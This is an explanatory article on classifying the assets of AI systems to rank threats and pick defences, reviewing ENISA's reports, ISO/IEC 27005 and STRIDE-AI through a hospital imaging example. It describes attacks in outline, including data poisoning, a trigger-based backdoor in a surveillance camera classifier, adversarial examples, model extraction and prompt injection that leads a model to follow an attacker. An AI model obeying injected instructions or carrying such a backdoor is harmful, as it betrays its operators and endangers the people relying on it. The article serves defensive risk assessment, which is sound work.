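# Classifying the assets of AI systems across their lifecycle to rank threats and choose defences

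## Assets, threats and the stages of an AI system's life

In AI security, asset classification means listing the things in and around an AI system that need protection and sorting them into groups. These assets include the data and the model, as well as the engineers and their tools, documents and procedures. Government agencies, standards bodies and researchers have published such classifications, and organisations use them to work out what could go wrong, which dangers to deal with first and which defences to pay for. A classification most obviously helps to identify what could go wrong. It is less clear how far it can settle which dangers to prioritise and which defences to choose, because those decisions also depend on what a particular system does and who might want to attack it.

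Most of these systems use machine learning rather than rules written by engineers. Engineers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training program that changes the weights step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples in the training data. This matters for security because anyone who can alter the data can alter the system's behaviour without touching its code, and because the finished weights carry traces of the data.

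### The basic vocabulary

An asset is anything of value to a person or organisation that therefore needs protection. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a study of threats to AI by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses this definition and counts processes and people as assets alongside data and software. A threat is something that could harm an asset, whether through malice, accident or natural causes. A vulnerability is a weakness in an asset that a threat can exploit. A control, or defence, is a measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a criminal who sells personal details (the threat) might log in to a shop's system with an administrator's reused password (the vulnerability) and copy the customer database (the asset). A second login check (the control) would make this theft less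 likely and so reduce the risk.

The general standard on the subject is ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). Its definitions are close to these, with two refinements. A control can have vulnerabilities of its own, so the second login check may need protecting too. Residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are in place, can include risks that nobody has identified.

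That last point is more pressing for AI than for ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of mathematical security proofs found in cryptography. Engineers adopt many defences because these appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

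Security specialists usually ask whether an asset keeps three properties:

- Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the asset. It fails when an outsider gets a chatbot to repeat medical records from its training data.
- Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the asset and that it does what it should. It fails when small changes to a stop sign cause a car's vision model to classify it as a speed limit sign.
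- Availability means that the people who rely on the asset can use it when they need it. It fails when an attacker floods a model with inputs chosen to consume as much computing time as possible, and everyone else has to wait.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks in much the same way, but use their field's term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add misuse, which means getting round the owner's limits on what a model may be used for. Misuse does not fit well with the other three. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the company loses no data and its service still runs, but people outside the company are in danger. A list that starts from what an organisation values can easily leave such people out. ENISA raises a similar point about European data protection law, under which the "asset" is people's free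 exercise of their rights and not just the information about them.

### What each stage adds

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, divides an AI system's life into five phases. ENISA divides it into twelve stages, most of which subdivide the work on data and training. Seven stages are enough to follow the main changes. The example here is a hospital that builds a model to flag chest scans that may show a tumour.

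| Stage | What the hospital does | New assets |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decides what question the model should answer and what data that requires | Requirements, design documents, first risk assessment |
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans scans; radiologists label them | Raw and cleaned scans, labels, labelling tools, records of where each scan came from |
| Training | Runs the training program, often starting from a model that someone else built | Training code and settings, the borrowed model, the finished weights |
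| Testing | Measures errors on scans held back from training | Test set, results, notes on known weaknesses |
| Deployment | Connects the model to the scanners and the patient record system | The running service, its interface, its permissions on other systems |
| Operation | Uses the model daily, watches for errors, retrains it | Live inputs and outputs, logs, corrections from staff, new versions of the model |
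| Retirement | Shuts the model down and archives or deletes what is left | Archived data and weights, leftover backups, deletion records |

Test results are an easily overlooked asset, because an attacker can use them to find where the model fails. Deployment adds an interface through which people outside the development team can query the model. During operation, earlier stages can repeat. If the hospital retrains the model on its doctors' corrections, those corrections become training data, and ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in this way. Some threats during operation involve no attacker. ENISA describes how a sensor's readings can shift slowly over time, so that the live data no longer resemble the training data and the model's accuracy drops.

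Retiring an AI system creates few new assets, but the old ones can still cause harm. ETSI requires secure disposal when an organisation passes training data or a model to someone else, to stop security problems from spreading from one AI system to another.

The threats to a single asset, such as the hospital's scans, also change from stage to stage. During collection, data engineers, partner clinics and perhaps commercial data brokers handle the scans, and the main worry is that someone inserts false records. During labelling, a careless or bribed contractor may mislabel the scans, even if the scans themselves are safe. During training, the data sit on powerful shared computers next to software from many outside suppliers. At this stage, ETSI requires developers to keep non-public training data inside separate development and training environments. In the archive, the people with access are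 storage administrators, and the likely failure is a forgotten backup with an old password.

The property that most needs protection also changes. Before training, integrity is most urgent because a corrupted scan can affect the model. Afterwards, confidentiality matters most, because a leak would expose patients just as badly as before, while tampering with the archive affects the finished model only if the hospital trains on it again. The archive is also useful as evidence. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and asks them to record at least the source of such data and when they obtained it. Without those records, a developer who hears of a poisoned website cannot tell whether its pages went into the model. An asset list entry that says only "training data" omits these differences between stages.

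### The attacks that recur

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model misbehaves. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning. The model works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in an image, and then gives the output the attacker chose. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker using such a backdoor normally has to control part of the training data and the inputs to the live system, although control of the training code can serve instead.

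An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a finished model to make a mistake. The attacker changes only the input, not the model.

In model theft, an attacker copies the model's weights, for instance from a badly guarded server. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to work out details of its design or weights, without having to break in. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the hospital had trained its model only on cancer patients, successful membership inference would come close to revealing a patient's diagnosis, even if the scans were kept secure.

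Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. It is possible because the application combines the operator's instructions and untrusted text into a single input. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page or document that the system later retrieves, without interacting with the model directly. Prompt injection can do more harm to agents' users and operators, because agents are AI systems that act through tools, such as by running code or making payments.

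Finally, an attacker can alter a third-party code library or ready-made model before the developer installs it. The developer may then ship a tampered system despite doing everything else correctly.

Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks, such as those on the platforms where AI systems run, to the older cybersecurity catalogues. That makes sense for a work on machine learning, but a team using only a list of AI attacks would miss the reused password from the shop example, which would work just as well for stealing a model's weights.

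### Two places to start looking

ISO/IEC 27005 offers two approaches to finding risks, both described in PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a guide from a company that runs training courses on the standard. In the asset-based approach, the team identifies its assets and examines each one's threats and vulnerabilities in detail. The hospital would take the labelling tool, ask who can log in and what they could change, and then move on to the next asset. In the event-based approach, the team starts from the sources of risk and what they want, and builds broad scenarios. The hospital might start with a criminal gang that wants a ransom, decide that stopping all scan readings would give the gang the most leverage, and only then ask which systems the gang would have to reach.

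The asset-based approach depends on its list of assets being right, and often it is not. *Risk Management Practices in Information Security* (2020), a survey of organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found only 16 that documented their assets. Only 19% of responses described the documentation as always up to date, and 88% described the work as mostly manual. The sample is tiny and the survey was not about AI, but AI projects probably make the problem worse, since each retraining produces new versions of data and weights to track.

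Thales, a technology company, adds two complaints from practice: teams repeatedly find the same threats under different assets, and they may overlook how assets depend on one another. The second is more serious for AI. A labelling tool looks unimportant when listed on its own, but the quality of the hospital's model depends on the labels the tool produces. Recording dependencies in the inventory partly addresses this problem, but someone still has to trace them.

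Event-based work has the opposite weakness. It can only find scenarios that participants think of, so it may miss a dull component that no one imagines an attacker wanting. It also stays at a high level. According to PECB, the asset-based approach is the one that leads to specific treatments, so a team that stops at "a gang halts our scan readings" does not yet know what to fix. *Security Risk Assessment in Internet of Things Systems* (2018) draws a similar contrast, in which assessments that start from assets stay centred on what is critical while particular threats come and go, and those that start from threats tend to suit the current threat landscape better.

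The method a team starts with strongly affects which risks it finds before it runs out of time, although some specialists think the choice matters little. O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, a handbook chapter, reports that the British standard BS 7799-3 regards the two methods as fundamentally identical, because an event is a threat exploiting a vulnerability and its consequence is a compromised asset. *AssessITS* (2024), a guide to risk assessment for organisations, likewise observes that NIST's three starting points (threats, assets and vulnerabilities) cover the same factors in a different order. These specialists are right in principle, since a team with unlimited time would find the same risks either way. Because time is limited, there is good reason to use both methods, which ISO/IEC 27005 itself presents as complementary, according to Drata, a compliance company.

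Neither approach ranks anything by itself. The hospital may know that its weights and labels are assets, and that a thief could copy the weights or a contractor could corrupt the labels, but not know which threat to deal with first. To decide, it must estimate each threat's likelihood (who would try, and with what access) and impact (what a rival gains from the weights, or what happens to a patient whose tumour the model misses). ISO/IEC therefore define the level of a risk as the combination of its consequences and their likelihood.

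The sources disagree on whether an asset list helps estimate likelihood or impact. *AssessITS* treats "asset-oriented" and "impact-oriented" as two names for one approach, whereas PECB links the asset-based approach with likelihood and leaves consequence and severity to the event-based one. Each is partly right, because an asset's value helps indicate how much its loss would hurt, and its weaknesses help indicate how easily an attack would succeed. But neither shows whether anyone intends to attack, and the harm from a wrong output depends on what people do with it. Most of the popular methods grade these estimates as high, medium or low, for example, which *Security Risk Assessment in Internet of Things Systems* criticises as subjective and imprecise. Two assessors can therefore rank the threats differently even when they start from the same list of assets.

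## The EU cybersecurity agency's six categories of AI assets

In December 2020 ENISA published a list of the assets in AI systems, sorted them into six categories and matched the categories with threats. The agency intended this work as a common baseline that specialists in health care, transport or energy could use to assess the risks of their own systems.

ENISA compiled the lists from specifications, white papers and research literature rather than from records of attacks, and a working group reviewed the results. The group's members worked for companies such as Airbus, AXA and Mastercard, for universities, and for public bodies such as Germany's information security office and Italy's data protection authority. They concentrated on machine learning because most AI systems relied on it, and left other branches of AI for later.

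### Seventy-two kinds of asset

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, public datasets, labelled data, training data, testing data |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, hyper-parameters, trained models, model performance |
| Actors | 8 | Data scientists, data owners, cloud providers, end users |
| Processes | 13 | Data collection, labelling, feature selection, tuning, maintenance |
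| Environment/tools | 16 | Cloud services, processors, software libraries, monitoring tools |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, data governance policies, model architecture, test cases |

Hyper-parameters are settings that engineers choose for the training program, such as how often it adjusts the weights. Feature selection means keeping only the parts of each record that matter most to the model. An access control list records who may read or change a file.

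The list's main strength is its breadth. Data and models, which an engineer would probably name first, make up only 21 of the 72 entries. ENISA lists labelling as a process, labels as data and the people who handle them as actors, so a hospital using the list has to think about each separately.

Artefacts are the most mixed category. Most are documents, designs and by-products of development, but ENISA also includes the software frameworks and custom chips on which a finished model runs, though these would fit just as well under tools. Other entries overlap, so the total of 72 is a poor measure of how much an organisation has to protect. "Model parameters" and "training parameters" have nearly the same definition, and data pre-processing appears both as an algorithm among the models and as an activity among the processes.

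ENISA lists kinds of asset, whereas an asset inventory lists particular ones, such as the chest scans from one clinic, the server that holds them and the person in charge of them. An organisation can use ENISA's 72 entries as a checklist when it compiles its inventory, but it still has to identify its own assets.

### Twelve stages, and data that change their name

ENISA's twelve lifecycle stages are business goal definition, data ingestion, data exploration, data pre-processing, feature selection, model selection or building, model training, model tuning, transfer learning, model deployment, model maintenance and business understanding. In transfer learning, developers take a model that someone else has trained and train it further for their own purpose. In business understanding, the organisation works out whether the model is worth having. The stages don't strictly follow this order. For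 example, tuning usually happens during training, and ENISA advises companies to estimate a model's business impact before deployment and check it afterwards.

Many assets belong to several stages. ENISA assigns training data to model selection, model training and transfer learning. It assigns data scientists to eleven of the twelve stages, more than any other asset except processors, which it assigns to all twelve. Someone who bribes or deceives a data scientist may therefore gain access to almost any stage.

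ENISA changes the name of data as people work on them, so training data do not appear under data ingestion, although that is when an organisation collects them. The hospital's scans would be "raw data" at ingestion. At pre-processing, once radiologists had labelled them and engineers had cleaned them, they would become a "labelled data set" and a "pre-processed data set". During feature selection they would be a "metric data set", meaning measurements in numerical form, and only after that "training data". The scans the hospital held back would be "testing data" or a "validation data set".

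These names fit the way threats to the same scans change from stage to stage. But a team that looks up "training data" will find three fairly late stages, even though the scans may have been easiest to corrupt earlier, under a different name. The team has to record for itself which dataset came from which. ENISA's stated objectives included covering the dependencies between assets and identifying their owners, but the annex that defines the assets lists only each asset's category, definition and stages.

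### From assets to threats

ENISA describes a threat-modelling method with five steps:

1. Objectives: decide which security properties the system should have.
2. Survey: map the system's components, how they interact and which outside systems they depend on.
3. Assets: pick out the components whose security is critical.
4. Threats: work out what could stop those assets from meeting the objectives.
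5. Vulnerabilities: find out, usually from known attacks, whether the system is open to each threat.

The hospital might decide that nobody should be able to alter its model's readings (objectives), map the route from scanner to patient record (survey), and single out the finished weights (assets). It would then ask how someone could replace the weights (threats) and whether its own server would allow it (vulnerabilities). To identify threats, ENISA considered assets individually and in groups and looked for their failure modes, the ways they can stop doing what they should.

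ENISA sorted the resulting threats into eight classes, which it took from its general work on cybersecurity:

| Class | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity or abuse | 39 | An attacker inserts false records into training data |
| Unintentional damage | 19 | A dataset leaves out part of the population |
| Failures or malfunctions | 15 | The system lacks the computing power it needs |
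| Legal | 9 | A supplier breaks data protection law |
| Eavesdropping, interception or hijacking | 5 | A thief copies data in transit |
| Physical attacks | 5 | Someone destroys the servers |
| Outages | 2 | The communication network goes down |
| Disasters | 2 | A flood puts the hardware out of action |

These entries add up to 96. ENISA counts 74 threats, because some appear in more than one class. Counting each name once gives 72, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Only about half of the entries are in the three classes that mainly concern deliberate attacks, so a team that went through the whole list would spend much of its time on accidents, poor planning and broken contracts.

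For each threat, ENISA lists the categories of asset that it affects and says whether it could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A set of rules then extends the damage to ten further properties:

| Further property | Damage that may affect it |
|---|---|
| Authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability | Integrity |
| Authorisation | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Robustness | Availability and integrity |
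| Safety | Integrity or availability |
| Trustworthiness | Integrity, confidentiality and availability |
| Transparency, explainability, personal data protection | Any of the three |

Non-repudiation means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. ENISA reasons that a loss of integrity may also mean a loss of accountability, because tampering makes it harder to trace actions to whoever was responsible. A system that someone has corrupted or shut down may also be less safe because it may not operate properly. ENISA gives an example of how each kind of damage can affect personal data protection. Combining several datasets about the same person can expose private details, biased input data can lead a system to refuse someone a service, and an outage can cut people off from their own records.

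The rules are easy to apply but do little to separate serious threats from minor ones. ENISA's wording switches between "and" and "or" without explanation, but the intention seems to be that damage to any one of the properties in a rule is enough. If so, every loss of integrity may affect all ten further properties. Integrity appears in 60 of the 96 entries, so the rules produce the same result for most threats. For example, a wrong label on a holiday photo has the same list of consequences as a wrong label on a tumour.

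They also miss at least one important connection. Under the rules, a breach of confidentiality alone never affects safety. But ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a follow-up study, describes how an attacker who knows a model's parameters can calculate which small change to an input will best mislead it. A thief who copied the hospital's weights could use them to work out how to alter a scan so that the model missed a tumour, and the breach of confidentiality would then have led to a patient being harmed.

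### A backdoor in a surveillance camera

One of ENISA's examples shows how the lists fit together. A surveillance camera sends pictures to an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category. Before the model is trained, an attacker adds a training example that pairs a certain pixel pattern with the label "policeman". Later, the attacker walks past the camera holding a gun and wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, and no alarm goes off.

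ENISA calls this a backdoor or insert attack on training datasets and places it under nefarious activity. It lists data as the affected category and integrity as the damaged property. A team can then turn to the asset annex, where the relevant entries are training data and, because the attack depends on a false label, the labelled dataset. Together, these entries cover the pre-processing, model selection, model training and transfer learning stages. Under the rules, a loss of integrity also affects the further properties, including safety and accountability. Safety is affected because an armed person has got past the camera, and accountability because investigators may struggle to find out who planted the example.

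This result would usefully tell a team that had never heard of backdoors which data to protect and during which stages. But the affected assets don't include the classifier, even though it contains the backdoor once training is over. If the owner installed copies of the model in ten other buildings, the same T-shirt would work in all of them, and protecting the original data would no longer help. The four stages also end before deployment, after which the camera takes the live picture of the T-shirt that sets off the backdoor.

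The team also cannot learn from the lists how the attacker reached the training data, though a bribed contractor, a stolen password and a public dataset that anyone can edit would each call for a different defence. The entry would be the same whether the camera guarded a bank vault or a bicycle shed, so it does not help the team judge how much harm the attack could do.

### Problems with the classification

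ENISA lists processes, tools and models as the assets affected by data poisoning, but not data. It also leaves data out of the entry for data tampering. A team that searched for threats to its data would therefore miss both. It would find the camera backdoor, but a search for threats to models would not.

The likely explanation is that ENISA used the list of affected assets for more than one purpose. Some entries list what the threat harms, while others list what the attack passes through or who could carry it out. For instance, ENISA lists only "actors" as affected by the insider threat, although it describes insiders who expose data and models. The poisoning entry makes sense on this reading, since an attacker might exploit weak login checks in a tool, interfere with a process and so change the model. A team needs to read the full description of each threat to tell which meaning applies.

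ENISA puts 21 threats in more than one class because the same thing can happen by accident or on purpose. This is sensible, since the cause affects the choice of defence. Clearer instructions might help a tired labeller but would not stop a malicious one. The details are less convincing. ENISA puts label manipulation in three classes, and says it affects availability and integrity when it is deliberate, only availability when it is accidental, and confidentiality and integrity when it counts as a malfunction. It is hard to see how accidental mislabelling could leave integrity intact. ENISA also puts the corruption of data indexes, which help software find records quickly, in the legal class, but its description there is about attacks, system crashes and lost connections.

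ENISA defines an asset as anything of value, so its list mixes security with ordinary business planning. The artefacts include "value proposition and business model", and a matching threat is that an organisation does not understand AI well enough to make money from it. ENISA itself concedes that another of its threats, dependence on a single supplier, may not be a cybersecurity threat. Although a security team will probably want to leave the business model to someone else, the broad definition is useful because it also covers a system's requirements. A mistake in these can do real damage, for instance if nobody considered how serious a leak from a medical system would be.

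In a footnote, ENISA makes a more important assumption, that the sources of data are already protected and secure. It also covers the sensors that collect data, communication networks and cloud infrastructure only briefly, and refers readers to its other reports. The work needed some such limit to stay manageable. But many developers take data from public websites or buy it from brokers, and ENISA's own list of threats includes brokers who supply manipulated data. Anyone who applies the list of assets to a system with uncontrolled sources has to assess those sources separately.

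The largest gap concerns systems in use. ENISA assigns no asset in the data category to deployment or maintenance, even though it tells organisations to monitor a model's inputs during maintenance and to retrain the model on recent data when its accuracy falls. ENISA defines "raw data" broadly enough to include live inputs but places it only at ingestion. The model's outputs and usage logs have no entries of their own either, although ENISA lists the tools that monitor the system.

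Prompts are missing too, both those that users type and the standing instructions that an operator gives to a language model. The omission is understandable in a report from 2020, when few organisations had built products on such models. A year later, ENISA included the language model GPT-3 among 40 common algorithms, but treated it as a tool for classifying text and did not mention prompt injection. The nearest threat in that study is the use of adversarial examples, which rely on small changes to an input, whereas an attacker who injects a prompt does not need to keep the changes small.

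ENISA mentions disposal when it introduces the lifecycle, but none of its twelve stages covers retirement, and the last is business understanding. If the hospital switched off a system, its archived weights and old backups would still count as models and data, but someone working through the list of stages would find no reminder to look for them.

The six categories have generally lasted better than the entries inside them. User prompts and live inputs fit under data, and an operator's instructions could go under artefacts with requirements and policies, though agents' assets are harder to place. An organisation that adopts the categories today should therefore treat the 72 entries as a first draft. It should also add a retirement stage to the lifecycle.

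### Why ENISA did not rank the threats

ENISA defines threat modelling as identifying threats and eventually "listing and prioritizing them", but none of its five steps involves setting priorities. Under "potential impact", the threat annex lists the properties that a threat could damage, but ENISA doesn't estimate how bad the damage would be or how likely the threat is.

The same is true of attackers. ENISA describes cybercriminals, insiders, states, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, competitors, and unskilled people who run attack programs written by others. It explains in a footnote that the order implies no ranking, because AI systems are so varied and organisations use them in so many sectors. ENISA gives a similar reason for leaving likelihood and impact to later studies of particular sectors, and for covering vulnerabilities, the last of its five steps, only briefly. Whether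 a system is vulnerable to an attack depends on how its owner built it and how people use it, which a report on AI in general cannot cover.

This reasoning is sound. Terrorists may want to take control of driverless cars, as ENISA suggests, but are unlikely to care about a model that sorts a company's invoices. A single ranking for both systems would mislead at least one of the owners. But without any ranking, a small company faces 96 entries in no order of importance. ENISA could have noted, for instance, which attacks require inside access and which ones anybody on the internet could attempt, without choosing a sector. That would have given teams part of what they need to estimate likelihood.

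ENISA warns that companies considering only their own expected losses may assume that incidents are unlikely, accept very high risks and keep postponing spending on security. European data protection law requires organisations to match their security measures to the risk to people's rights and freedoms. A hospital following this principle would rank a leak of patient records by the harm it could do to patients, even if the hospital's own losses would be small.

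### From threats to controls

ENISA's 2021 study took up the vulnerabilities and controls that the earlier report had left out. The agency reviewed more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and consulted the same working group. It then reduced the threats to six:

- evasion, which relies on adversarial examples;
- "oracle" attacks, in which someone queries a model to learn about its design or its training data;
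- poisoning of the data or the model;
- disclosure of the data or the model;
- compromise of a component, such as a software library;
- failure or malfunction.

Seven narrower threats come under these headings. The study leaves out threats to the supporting infrastructure, although the 2020 list had included some.

ENISA lists vulnerabilities for every threat, and one or more controls for every vulnerability. It considers one threat, poisoning, possible at eight of the ten stages in the study's simplified lifecycle, all except testing and evaluation.

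| Vulnerability to poisoning | Controls |
|---|---|
| The model is easy to poison | Choose a more resilient design; keep security measures up to date; assess how exposed the model is |
| There is too little data to resist poisoning | Enlarge the training dataset |
| The organisation manages access rights badly | Give each role only the access it needs |
| The organisation manages data badly | Apply data security requirements |
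| Nobody has defined what normal operation looks like | Define and monitor indicators |
| Staff have not considered such attacks | Train everyone involved |
| The team uses data it does not control | Check all data |
| The team uses unsafe data or borrowed models | Use reliable sources |
| The team has no control for poisoning | Test the model for poisoning after evaluation |
| Nobody looks for poisoned records | Remove suspicious records |
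| Access protection is weak | Apply the organisation's rules on identity and login |

ENISA also explains how to implement many of the controls. One resilient design is bagging, in which developers train several models on different samples of the data and combine their answers, so that a few poisoned records have less influence. To test an image classifier for a backdoor, ENISA suggests a technique called STRIP, in which testers disturb a picture in various ways and check whether the model's answers change. The answers should vary for a normal picture. If they stay the same, the picture may contain a trigger that outweighs everything else in it. STRIP can take too much computing time to be practical for large datasets.

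The table is a good checklist, but the link between vulnerability and control is sometimes trivial. For example, the vulnerability "lack of control for poisoning" is the absence of the control that ENISA recommends for it. Most of the vulnerabilities are also general enough to apply to almost any organisation, so a team still has to find out which ones it has.

The table also doesn't show which of the thirteen controls to adopt first, though some work better than others against particular kinds of poisoning. ENISA notes that enlarging the dataset works better against attackers who want to make a model less accurate than against those who want to plant a backdoor. That would probably make it a poor choice for the owner of the surveillance camera. Checking where the pictures came from, removing suspicious ones and testing for triggers would be more relevant. The owner could work this out from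 ENISA's descriptions of the controls, but only after deciding that a backdoor was the main worry, which requires some idea of who might attack the camera and why.

The study lists 37 controls across all the threats, of which ENISA classes 11 as organisational, 10 as technical and 16 as specific to machine learning. More than half are therefore ordinary security measures, such as keeping documentation and protecting test environments. ENISA included them because it believed that measures specific to machine learning would give only a partial picture of the work needed. One organisational control is to include machine-learning applications in the organisation's asset management, so that every asset is in an inventory and has an owner.

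Otherwise, the study makes little visible use of assets. ENISA states that it mapped the threats to the assets in its earlier report, but the tables connecting threats, vulnerabilities and controls have no column for assets, so a team could follow them without looking at the 72 entries in the asset list. The list is still useful for working out where to apply each control. For example, "Give each role only the access it needs" is hard to carry out without a list of the roles and what they need to access.

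Some controls have drawbacks. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what anyone can learn about one person from a model, can greatly reduce the model's performance. Making a model easier to explain can also make it easier to attack. Limiting the information a model gives its users may achieve little, since researchers have often mounted attacks with very little information. ENISA adds that nobody has tested the machine-learning controls in depth or agreed on a standard way to compare them, so a team that knows its main threat still cannot be sure which defence will reduce the risk most.

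ENISA again leaves users to set their own priorities. One of its 37 controls is a risk analysis that covers the attacker's motives, the sensitivity of the data, the hosting arrangements and the design of the model. Almost all of this information is specific to the system, so the team can at most use an asset classification as a reminder to collect it.

### The three layers of the 2023 framework

Polemi and Praça (2023), in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, a report for ENISA, treat AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing security. Their framework has three layers:

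- Layer I covers ordinary cybersecurity for the buildings, networks, computers and services that an AI system depends on.
- Layer II covers what is specific to AI, including the six asset categories and the threats and controls from the earlier reports.
- Layer III covers particular sectors, with guidance for energy, health, cars and telecommunications.

In the hospital, Layer I would include the password rules and the protection of the server room, and Layer II would include the training data and the model. Layer III would add risks specific to medicine, such as an attacker intercepting the wireless signals between a medical device and a carer's equipment. Layer I improves most on ENISA's 2020 report, because that report covered cloud services and networks only briefly.

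Polemi and Praça also give more attention to ranking. They describe the result of a risk analysis as a list of threats to all of an organisation's assets, with a risk level for each. For realistic estimates of those levels, they recommend studying potential attackers' means, motives and opportunities. They do not supply any levels, and note that AI still needs a widely accepted scale for measuring threats.

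Another change concerns social harm. In 2020, transparency and accountability were properties that a team derived from confidentiality, integrity and availability. Polemi and Praça treat the loss of either one as a separate threat, alongside bias and unfairness. This is an improvement, because a model can produce unfair results even if nobody has broken into it, tampered with it or shut it down. It also makes ranking harder. Polemi and Praça want organisations to analyse how such threats affect different people, groups and society as a whole before estimating the risks, and a security team may not have the knowledge to do this.

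The framework includes one of the few pieces of evidence in the three reports on how likely attacks are. In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues of 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry, 2.1% (about three people) reported evasion attacks and 1.4% (about two) reported poisoning. Most of the attacks that participants reported were on ordinary computer infrastructure. This supports putting basic security first, but there are too few cases to support much more. The survey is also several years old, and it could only count attacks that somebody had noticed, which would exclude the camera backdoor until someone wore the T-shirt.

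The framework's layer for individual sectors consists mostly of references to existing guidance. ENISA began the more detailed work separately with two case studies, one on medical imaging and one on forecasting electricity demand. It published them at the same time as the framework, according to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*. They are closer to the sector studies that the 2020 report had called for.

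The asset list did not change in 2023. Polemi and Praça repeat the six categories, with examples from the original entries, and use the same lifecycle. They acknowledge, however, that ENISA's earlier studies had not covered an AI system's whole life, up to decommissioning, or its whole supply chain. Organisations that want to use the list should check whether ENISA has revised it since June 2023 and, if not, add the missing assets themselves.

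## STRIDE-AI and threats derived from how assets fail

ENISA lists the threats to each category of asset, but a team whose asset is not listed has to work out the threats itself. In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published a procedure for deriving threats from the ways an asset can fail. They extended the method to more assets and gave fuller instructions in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022).

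STRIDE-AI uses the same six categories of asset as ENISA's 2020 report, and ENISA names Damiani as a member of the working group behind that report. Because the two are not independent, their agreement is only weak evidence that the categories are right.

### The six threats in STRIDE

STRIDE was made for ordinary software. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, an internal Microsoft memo, recommended that the company's product teams check their designs for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the name:

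- Spoofing means posing as another user or system, for instance with a fake login page that collects passwords.
- Tampering means changing data without permission.
- Repudiation means doing something wrong and being able to deny it, perhaps because the system keeps no log.
- Information disclosure means exposing information to people who should not see it.
- Denial of service means making a system unusable for a time, for instance by crashing it.
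- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that a user should not have, such as an administrator's.

Engineers can't tell from the six words alone where in a system to look for threats. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes how the company dealt with this. Engineers draw a diagram of the system's processes, its data stores, the people and systems outside it, and the data that flow between them. They mark where data cross from a less trusted area to a more trusted one, then check each element for the threats that usually affect its type. With a log, for example, they consider whether someone could delete entries to hide an action. Microsoft had previously relied on brainstorming, but even experts left gaps and could not easily repeat their results.

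Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* (2006) acknowledges that checking each component separately cannot prove that the whole system is secure. Threats often appear only when two systems are connected. Such connections are common in AI, where one organisation may train a model on another's data.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a safety engineering method that began in the military and spread to aerospace, car making and other industries. Engineers take one part of a product, write down what it is for, list the ways it could fail and trace the effects of each failure. For example, a brake hose carries fluid to a car's brakes. If it leaks (the failure mode), the car takes longer to stop (the effect). Engineers usually also rank the failures, often by multiplying three scores into a "risk priority number", and deal with the worst first.

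FMEA does not require imagining an attacker, since a hose leaks whether it has worn out or someone has cut it. This suits machine learning, where the same fault in a dataset can come from carelessness or malice. But analysing failures alone reveals little about how someone might cause one on purpose, so Mauri and Damiani use STRIDE for that.

### From failures to threats

Mauri and Damiani list the assets produced at each stage of a model's life, from requirements to maintenance. Their 2021 paper covers seven kinds of data, and their 2022 paper covers 18 assets: eight kinds of data, six assets connected with models and four artefacts, such as the model's architecture. Neither paper analyses the other three categories (actors, processes and tools) in the same detail, so a bribed radiologist would appear only as a possible cause of bad data.

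The data assets include "inferences", meaning the outputs of a live model, and special test cases for checking a model already in use. STRIDE-AI therefore covers systems in operation somewhat better than ENISA's list does, but it too lacks prompts and a retirement stage.

The 2022 paper suggests 16 questions or groups of questions about each asset's functions, its failures and their effects. They include what the asset must not do, how someone could misuse it, and what has gone wrong with it before. The people responsible for an asset describe its functions, and security analysts later match its failures to threats.

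Mauri and Damiani make that match using six security properties, which they call the CIA3-R hexagon. The letters stand for confidentiality, integrity, three properties beginning with A, and non-repudiation. Each STRIDE threat violates one of these properties.

| Threat | Property | What the property means for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An output verifiably came from the model |
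| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or produces |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output |
| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
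| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised people can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

The definition of availability is usefully broad. If poisoned data make a model give random answers, the model counts as unavailable even though its server is running normally. Most of the other definitions concern a model's outputs, so they fit datasets poorly. For a set of labels, for example, a team would have to interpret "authenticity" to mean that the labels came from the people who supposedly wrote them.

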